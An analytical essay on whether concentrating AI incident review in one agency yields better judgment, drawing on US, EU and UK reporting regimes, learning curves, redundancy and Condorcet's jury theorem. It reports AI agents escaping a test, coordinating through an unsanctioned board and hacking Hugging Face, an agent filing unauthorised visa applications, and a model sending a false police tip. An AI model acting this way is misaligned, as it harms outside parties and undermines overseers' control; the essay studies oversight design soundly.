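# Does Concentrating AI Incident Review in One Body Build Better Judgment?

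## The question and how AI incidents are reviewed in 2026

Reviewing an AI incident means finding out what happened when an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that people had set on it, and deciding how serious the event was and what should change. At the end of 2026, the companies that build AI models investigate their own failures, and private auditors and outside evaluators examine some systems. State offices in the US, national authorities in Europe and an office of the European Commission receive reports under laws that differ in what they cover. Several researchers and legislators want to concentrate parts of this work in fewer organizations, and some of their proposals would give them to a single national agency.

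The question here is whether one experienced body that reviewed every case would find more failures, and judge them better, than many separate reviewers do. Such an agency might also be worth having for its legal powers or its independence from developers, but those are separate questions. There is little direct evidence from AI. Most of the usable evidence comes from hospitals, mammogram reading, inspection, auditing, courts and accident investigation, which have a longer record of concentrating work or spreading it out.

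In July 2026, several AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got past the limits of a test at OpenAI. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, gave that account in a letter to the UK's AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked which reporting requirements applied. Two companies, California, the EU and the British parliament all had some claim on the case, but neither California's nor the EU's reporting rules required an independent outside investigation. California officials said that the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara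 for the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and in GovAI's view they left important questions open.

### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on how to define an AI incident as of July 2025, and the US government has since added its own definition. A broad definition works best for comparing reviewers, so here an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set on it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In an investigation, reviewers look for the cause of an incident or near miss after it happens. In an audit, they check a developer's systems, or whether the developer keeps to its own safety commitments, before anything has gone wrong.

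Other writers define an incident differently. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, count an event only if someone suffered tangible or intangible harm that can be linked directly to an AI system's behaviour. Wei and Heim include near misses, but they distinguish incidents from two earlier conditions, a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, and a situation, in which the flaw meets an outside environment. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, such as a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident.

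The US government defines a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. If an attacker steered the agent, for instance by planting hostile text in material it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies distinguish control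 incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is under threat. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network on its own initiative causes both.

The definition of an incident determines how many cases a reviewer sees. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. One could argue that this was not an incident under Dixon and Frase's definition, but it very probably was one under the federal definition.

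Review also requires both detection and judgment, and either can fail without the other. Detection is noticing that a failure, or a pattern of failures, exists. Judgment is deciding correctly what caused a failure, how serious it is and what should change. When another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company did not notice until late September, by Hoefer's account. That was a failure of detection, regardless of how good the later analysis was. Reviewers judging a case can make two kinds of error. They can miss a real problem by passing it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless case as a problem. Any body can reduce its misses by flagging more cases, so the number of failures it has found means little unless its false alarms are also known.

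### Four jobs that one body could hold

Calls for a central body tend to combine four jobs with different requirements: receiving reports, investigating them, judging them, and auditing developers before anything goes wrong. Receiving reports requires a form and an inbox. Investigating requires access, and the agency Ortega proposes would test a model extensively from the outside, see some of its internals, and read the developer's documents and technical results. Judging requires authority as well as knowledge, and a government may prefer not to give investigators that authority. Auditing requires a written standard so that all auditors check the same things.

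A country could therefore centralise one job and leave the rest where they are. For the question about experience, concentrated review means that one body receives, investigates and judges the cases. In dispersed review, several bodies each investigate and judge some of the cases. Either arrangement can include shared records that let every reviewer read every report, no matter who investigates it.

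Most of the design work so far concerns how incident reports are collected. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions along which reporting systems can vary.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments at various levels |
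| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What the recipient does afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The dimensions include neither the number of investigating bodies nor the accuracy of their findings. Wei and Heim say that incident investigation and analysis remain immature in AI, so there may have been little to classify.

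Two of their observations bear on concentration, and both count against having a single reporting channel. Knowledge of failures is scattered, so more channels bring in more reports. One study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% of them reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the agency's air traffic arm supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In this arrangement, many channels feed a shared database without a central judge.

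They also observe that systems that aim at both learning and accountability are rare, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Hoefer adds that a candid report on what failed, and on what the engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A body that receives reports, investigates them and also punishes could therefore see fewer cases than separate bodies would, and so gain less of the experience that is supposed to justify combining these roles.

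### Who receives what now

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company would not ordinarily do.

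New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's new regulation by calling for independent incident reporting that also covers what smaller actors do with AI. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that University of Toronto researchers had shown that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. A law that applies only to the largest companies would cover little of this activity.

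Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law of its kind in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Unless all the developers hire the same firm, auditing will be spread over several firms, each of which knows a few clients well.

In the EU, who receives an incident report depends on the kind of system. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to national regulators, as Wei and Heim describe. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Article 55 makes the European Commission's AI Office the main recipient. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Commission's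 November 2025 draft of the amendment also proposed concentrating some supervision in the AI Office, which would replace national authorities as the supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to alert federal officials. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance with ten voluntary practices, ranging from technical controls to notifying the government and informing the public. Hoefer, who recounts these events, describes channels to all three agencies. With the task force's own process, a developer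 may have four federal channels for reporting one incident.

The guidance leaves much of the judging to developers. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies can grade the same kind of event differently, and whoever pools their reports will have to grade them again. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated November 2, summarises a May workshop of more than 400 participants and lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as needing clarification.

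Britain has no reporting duty for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights looked at AI harms more generally, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. It found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them, which leaves some people without redress.

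### What the reformers want, and on what grounds

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase argued for a single investigator in a publication for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their "federated" reporting framework would be more centralised than the name suggests, because one authoritative government body would set minimum requirements for agencies and non-governmental organisations to adapt. Companies would have to report certain incidents, while others, including journalists and the public, could report voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents to find the root cause and recommend safety measures.

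Dixon and Frase begin with the poor quality of incident data. Two volunteer-run collections tried to capture AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents in September 2023, and the AIAAIC Repository held more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, but the two classified harm so differently that researchers could hardly compare them. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced inconsistent records. Transport boards had traced root causes and turned them into safety measures. These are good reasons for a common form and some kind of investigator, but they do not establish that one investigator would judge better than three. In their summary, Dixon and Frase do not claim that a board improves with the number of cases it handles.

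GovAI bases its case on independence and coverage. Its brief recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to failures during training, testing and internal use. The brief would also have developers preserve specified data and make it easier to establish which agent did what. To address the fear of punishment, it recommends a trial of safe harbour arrangements, which shield those who report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and somebody would check that they carried them out and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. None of the seven recommendations assigns investigations to a single body, and several competing investigators could meet them all.

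Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to proposing concentrated review. Under his scheme, one government agency would learn of an incident within 24 hours of its discovery, co-ordinate emergency containment where necessary, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures. He wants the agency to have a comprehensive awareness of threats, which is an argument about detection. He supports the rest of the scheme by analogy, arguing that nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research pose comparable dangers, so their incident regimes should be good templates. The scheme covers only extreme threats to national security from publicly deployed systems. As written, it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which came out of a test.

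In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focuses on legal power. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and, as a separate item, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee praises AISI as a centre of expertise but stresses that it is not a regulator and that voluntary co-operation guarantees neither disclosure of incidents nor action when public and company assessments differ. It would separate investigation from the final judgment by leaving decisions about acceptable risk to the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by expert institutions. The committee also says that government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right people, but it presents this as a matter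 of recruiting and keeping talent, which is a different question from whether those people should see every case.

The proposal for Utah differs most from the others because it deliberately gives up independence. Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy (a nonpartisan training programme), wrote it for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, government officials, developers and industry experts would investigate incidents together, looking for root causes with little emphasis on enforcement. Participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Sipics expects the practice to spread as others see a state and its companies share what they have learned. If other states copied it, the country would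 have more investigating bodies than it has now, and they would share records.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, opposes a government agency outright because it would be subject to political control. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president could dismiss the head of any new AI regulator at will. He would instead copy accounting, whose professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 reformers made its standard-setting board independent of the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the resulting standards. For AI, an independent board would write the standard and auditors would check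 each company against it. This too is a mixed design, with one body writing the rules and many people applying them. It would not by itself settle who investigates an incident, since an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without explaining why a model misbehaved.

Gadinis also gives the best example of a reviewer with a heavy caseload, Microsoft's internal Sensitive Uses review, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, about 450 of them in the past year. Its reviewers reason from precedent and can escalate a case to the chief executive. Gadinis cites the review to show that companies built governance before the law required any. Nothing in his account indicates whether the reviewers' recent decisions are better than their early ones.

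### The argument from experience

Anyone who argues for a single body because practice improves reviewers' judgment has to show that it does, and these proposals don't address that question. Hoefer comes close when he writes that a collection of odd events starts to reveal patterns that one event cannot. But separate reviewers with access to the same files could see the same patterns. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's failed test in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Detection improved across the industry within weeks, and no case had to be transferred to another reviewer.

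Researchers in other fields have studied experience more directly. Case volume is the number of cases a person or body handles in a given time. A volume-outcome relationship is the finding that providers who handle more cases tend to have better results. It has at least two possible explanations: learning by doing, in which handling more cases improves results, and selective referral, in which better providers attract more cases. If learning by doing explains the pattern, sending every AI incident to one new agency should in time make that agency good. If selective referral explains it, the extra cases won't improve the agency, which will be good only if its founders happened to pick the people who were already best.

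Case mix, meaning how difficult or severe a provider's cases are, can distort the comparison in either direction. A body that receives only the worst incidents will have poor results even if its work is excellent. The most informative studies therefore often use natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as the closure of a clinic, changes case volume for reasons unrelated to quality.

A single review body can learn from incidents and still miss its own errors. Reviewers with the same training, methods or information tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors), so colleagues from the same office are poorly placed to catch them. The usual remedy is an independent second review, in which someone who does not answer to the first reviewer examines the incident afresh. Britain would need one from the start if it gave the central role to AISI. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan,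 2026), a statement to Parliament on September 7, 2026, lists AISI among the organisations that had reported agents going beyond their operators' intentions that summer.

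## Theory: what more cases teach a reviewer, and what a second reviewer adds

A learning curve plots performance against the number of cases a person or organisation has handled. In its usual form, each doubling of experience cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If a new reviewer misses 30% of real problems after ten cases, and each doubling cuts that rate by a fifth, the reviewer will miss 24% after 20 cases, 19% after 40 and 17% after 60. If six new bodies split the same 60 cases equally, each would still miss 30%. After 600 cases the gap would be narrower, with the single reviewer missing 8% and each of the six bodies missing 14%. These numbers are illustrative, but on any curve of this shape, concentration helps most while cases are scarce.

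The learning curve applies to whoever does the learning. If an agency gives 30 investigators two cases each, the agency has handled 60 cases, but each investigator has handled only two. The agency as a whole learns only what the investigators write down or tell each other. The curve also depends on reviewers finding out when they were wrong, and in incident review they often don't.

### When experience turns into skill

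Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting flawed judgment, and Gary Klein, who had long studied firefighters and other professionals who judge well, expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that experience produces skilled intuition only under certain conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. People also need to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

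Chess meets both conditions, and so does work on a neonatal ward, where experienced nurses could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Long-range political forecasting does not, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's 15-year study predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots, but poor performance among experienced court judges, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors. Incident reviewers have much in common with the intelligence analysts, because both piece together what happened from partial evidence and aren't told the right answer afterwards.

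Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

AI incident review meets these conditions only in part. Failures do repeat. After OpenAI's failed test in the summer of 2026, other developers soon found similar cases of their own. But developers replace their models often, and a cue that pointed to the cause of a failure in one model may be of little use in the next. Kahneman and Klein give the comparable example of experienced firefighters facing a skyscraper fire in which the steel had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

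Feedback depends on what the reviewer is trying to decide. If the developer kept its logs, anyone can check whether an agent opened a connection to an outside network. Unlike air crash investigators, people reviewing AI incidents can also rerun the same model on the same task without the suspected cause and count how often the failure returns. They can do this only if the developer preserved the model and the environment it ran in, so GovAI's proposal that developers keep specified data would help reviewers learn as well as investigate.

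Severity is much harder to check, because nobody finds out whether a near miss would have turned into a disaster. Recommendations are hard to check too. If a failure does not recur after the developer fixes the configuration error that a reviewer blamed, the diagnosis may have been right, or the developer may have switched to a new model that would not have failed anyway. Reviewers are also more likely to find out about false alarms than about missed problems. Further work on a flagged case will often show that it was harmless, but a real problem that a reviewer passes as harmless normally gets no further work. A reviewer who saw only this feedback would learn to flag fewer cases.

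A central body could handle hundreds of cases and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not others. In their example, an auditor who is expert on hard data such as accounts receivable may do much less well at spotting signs of fraud. A central body might similarly become very good at reading logs but remain poor at telling whether a company's account is candid.

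Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their argument may apply less fully to incident investigation, which is slow and deliberate. Investigators can learn which records to request and which explanations to rule out early, even if they never learn whether their final verdicts were right. That should make them faster and more thorough, and probably somewhat more accurate, but we can't tell how much they improve from the number of cases they handle.

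A review body could also create its own feedback. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how airport X-ray machines insert fake threats into images of bags to help screeners detect the very rare real ones. A review body could likewise mix constructed incidents with known causes into its caseload and count how many it gets right. Six separate bodies could take the same test to show which was best.

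A written scoring rule may give reviewers some of the benefit of experience with less effort. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time. A scoring rule for incidents might make reviews more consistent in the same way, and six bodies could adopt it as easily as one.

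### Recognising a pattern across cases

The argument for bringing cases together is stronger when no single case reveals the problem. Suppose a type of failure causes six incidents a year on average, and a reviewer recognises it as a type after seeing three. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average number.

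A single body that receives every case misses the pattern only if fewer than three incidents occur that year. The probability of that is e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 18), or about 6%, so the body has a 94% chance of recognising the pattern. If six bodies instead share the cases equally and cannot see each other's records, each sees one incident a year on average and has an 8% chance of seeing three or more. The probability that all six miss the pattern is 0.92 to the sixth power, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one recognises it.

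The advantage depends heavily on how common the failure is:

| Average incidents a year | One body recognises the pattern | At least one of six separate bodies does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 94% | 39% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 60 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Pooling matters little for failures so common that everyone sees them, and it can't do much in a single year about very rare ones. The row for 12 incidents also applies to a failure that causes six incidents a year if the bodies keep their files for two years. The six separate bodies then reach 90%, so in that case the main drawback of separation is delay.

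The way cases are divided matters as well as the number of bodies, and equal shares are close to the worst case. If one body expected four of the six incidents and the other five bodies split the rest, the chance that someone would recognise the pattern within a year would rise to 77%. If each reviewer handles one company and a failure occurs only in one company's models, that company's reviewer sees all six incidents and does as well as a central body. Dividing cases by company would be a bad way to find a weakness that several companies share, because each reviewer might see it only once.

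The calculation depends only on how many cases a reviewer has read about, so it doesn't require one body to investigate or judge them all. With shared records, all six bodies can read about all six incidents, and the probability returns to 94%. Several readers could even do better than a single body. If a reader with at least three cases on file noticed the pattern only 70% of the time, one body would recognise it within the year with probability 66%. Two readers who noticed or overlooked it independently would reach 85%, though they would also see more patterns that weren't there.

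Shared records can do this only if someone reads them and the reports describe similar failures in similar terms, which reports in the two volunteer databases that Dixon and Frase compared did not. Written reports can also leave out what the investigator noticed. The neonatal nurses could not at first describe how they recognised an infection. Researchers had to interview them about specific incidents to identify the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme for other nurses. So sharing this kind of knowledge takes deliberate work, but it doesn't require every case to go to the same ward.

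### What a second reviewer adds

A second opinion requires two reviewers to examine the same case. Dispersed review does not necessarily provide one, because six bodies may each judge a sixth of the cases, leaving every case with only one judgment. If two reviewers both examine every case, the arrangement costs more money, but each reviewer gets as much experience as a single reviewer handling the full caseload would.

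Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of real problems. If their errors are independent, both miss the same problem with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A problem that defeats one reviewer is usually more likely to defeat the other, however. If each misses a fraction p of problems and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, and is zero when r is zero. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%. The second reviewer still helps, but catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of the 70% they would catch if r were zero.

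The cost comes in false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and a flag from either is enough. Two independent reviewers then flag 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of harmless cases. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect:

| Rule for flagging a case | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
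| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two may flag | 9% | 19.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must flag | 51% | 40.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) set out this trade-off more generally in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares organisations whose members make mistakes when they judge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each successive level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own, so a project that one rejects may still be approved by another. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. In incident review, flagging a case corresponds to approving a project, so a rule that either reviewer may flag is a polyarchy, and a rule that both must agree is a hierarchy.

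Whether a second reviewer is worth adding depends on how many of the cases are real problems and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose ten of 100 cases are real problems, and one reviewer finds seven of them and raises nine false alarms. Two independent reviewers, either of whom may flag a case, would on average find 9.1 and raise 17.1 false alarms. The second reviewer prevents 2.1 misses but adds 8.1 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm (ignoring the reviewer's salary). If only one case in 100 is a real problem, a miss has to be about 42 times as bad. That condition might be easy to meet for a break-in at another company, but not for a flood of minor reports.

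Correlation between the reviewers does not change these ratios. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer prevents half as many misses and adds half as many false alarms as with no correlation. The salary stays the same, so each prevented miss costs twice as much in wages.

There are compromises between the two rules. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given what each evaluation costs. A review body might let any one member open an investigation but require a majority to order a developer to make changes.

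Concentration also makes the quality of review depend more on who is in charge. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, modelled managers who choose other managers and showed that managerial quality varies more over time in a centralised system. An excellent head of a single AI review agency would improve every investigation in the country and probably choose good successors. If the head were bad, the country would have no other agency to compare this one with.

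### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, had already written about that last problem in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He thought administrators were too quick to treat overlapping agencies as waste. The paper begins with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot explained that he had been able to compensate with other features of the aircraft because a commercial airliner is a very redundant system.

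Landau made two separate arguments. The first, which draws on John von Neumann's proof that enough unreliable parts can form a reliable whole, is that the probability of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases (reproduced in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022, on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk). Three independent reviewers who each miss 30% of problems would together miss 2.7%, and four would miss less than 1%. The second argument is that an organisation needs some duplication to notice its own mistakes. If it had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", Landau wrote, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). The blog illustrates this with rockets. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and it became clear how excessive that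 was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

Landau's second argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a set of cases contains 100 real problems, and each of two reviewers finds 70 of them. If they work independently, about 49 problems will be on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. The same method here gives 70 × 70 / 49 = 100, the true number of problems. A single body has only one list, so it can't make this estimate.

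This estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 60 problems will be on both lists, and the estimated total falls to 82. Together the reviewers have found about 80 of the 100 problems, but they would conclude that they had missed only two. Agreement between reviewers who share a blind spot is therefore dangerous as well as uninformative, because it makes both look more reliable than they are.

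Adding reviewers also has a limit. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* explains that if one event can disable every backup in an engineered system, adding more backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the probability of that event. Suppose that 17.6% of problems are invisible to anyone who uses the standard method, and that each reviewer using it independently misses 15% of the others. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall, and two together miss 19.5%, as in the correlated case above. Ten reviewers would still miss 17.6%, so one person with a different method would help more than any number of additional reviewers using the standard one. Even without a common cause, perfect reliability is out of reach. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in human organizations*, points out that the theorem that unreliable parts can form a completely reliable system requires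 infinitely many parts, which to an economist means infinite cost.

Researchers have measured correlations of about 0.5 between the errors of AI models that act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes models made when choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges by the paper's measure. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

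The result is consistent with earlier work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI grader. These results are directly relevant to any review body that uses AI to sort or grade reports. They also show that hiring reviewers from different organisations may add less independence than one would expect, although they don't measure how correlated the errors of human investigators are.

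### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic mathematical case for asking more people. If each juror is right more than half the time and their votes are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct majority verdict, with the probability approaching certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. If jurors are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority verdict less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time.

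The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial. Under other assumptions, a small group can be best, and even an enormous one can be wrong. Much of the dispute is about independence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help, because it will tend to mislead them all in the same direction.

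Shared records help reviewers recognise patterns, but if every reviewer relies on the same developer's log files, six verdicts may provide little more evidence than one. A second reviewer adds more by collecting some evidence separately, for example by testing the model or interviewing different engineers.

Sharing conclusions can also lead reviewers to copy one another's mistakes. Suppose each juror would be right 70% of the time alone, but copies a respected colleague with probability f. When that colleague is wrong, each of the others votes correctly with probability 0.7 × (1 − f). The majority vote of a large jury is then likely to be right only if this probability is above one half, which requires f to be below about 29%. If an experienced central agency publishes its verdict first, later reviewers could easily defer to it more often than that. One solution is to let everyone read the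 incident reports but withhold the first reviewer's conclusions until the second has finished.

It may not be possible to make reviewers as independent as one would like. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Good investigators tend, for good reasons, to have similar training and look at the same evidence. Hossain and colleagues' results show that more independence does not always mean better verdicts. On one dataset, a mixed panel of leading and weaker models was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a safety dataset, where the leading models had a smaller lead, the mixed panel did better, with 71% against 68%.

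### Whether two reviewers both relax

All these calculations assume that a reviewer works equally hard with or without a colleague. Critics of redundancy plausibly reply that each reviewer may make less effort because the other exists. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work for taking agencies' behaviour as fixed, and models agencies that choose their own effort and may not share the aims of the government that appointed them. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding guards at nuclear facilities can increase the risks the guards are supposed to reduce.

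If two reviewers' errors are independent, both would have to become much less careful, each missing 55% of problems instead of 30%, before the pair did no better than one conscientious reviewer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each would have to miss only 42%, and one can imagine two busy agencies slipping that far.

Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing, and the experimental results are mixed. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, members of a pair each checked so much less that together they cross-checked about as many automated decisions as one person did.

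Cymek's own experiments were more favourable to redundancy. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team whose members could not see each other's results. Those who believed they were in a team put in no less effort than those working alone. People working alone found 40% of the targets and teams found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo inspectors. Teams also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per session, against 1.6 for people working alone. Studies of radiologists reading real mammograms have found smaller gains or none.

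In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted the marks to identify every target for the first three-quarters of the session and then stop. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. In the last quarter, teams still found 67% of the targets without the marks, while people working alone found 36%.

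The participants were mostly students doing a task of about an hour, with no budget to protect or relationship with a developer to maintain, so one shouldn't put too much weight on the exact figures. The danger seems greatest when the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and has other work to do. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people in that position checked much less, while those who couldn't see their partner's results did not reduce their checking. An agency asked to confirm a developer's finished report would usually be in the same position as the people who checked less.

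## Hospitals with more patients: the correlation and what can produce it

Since the 1970s, researchers have usually found lower death rates at hospitals that perform an operation often than at hospitals that perform it rarely. Surgery is a good place to look for learning by doing, because surgeons repeat similar procedures and soon find out whether the patient survived. AI incident reviewers often lack that kind of feedback.

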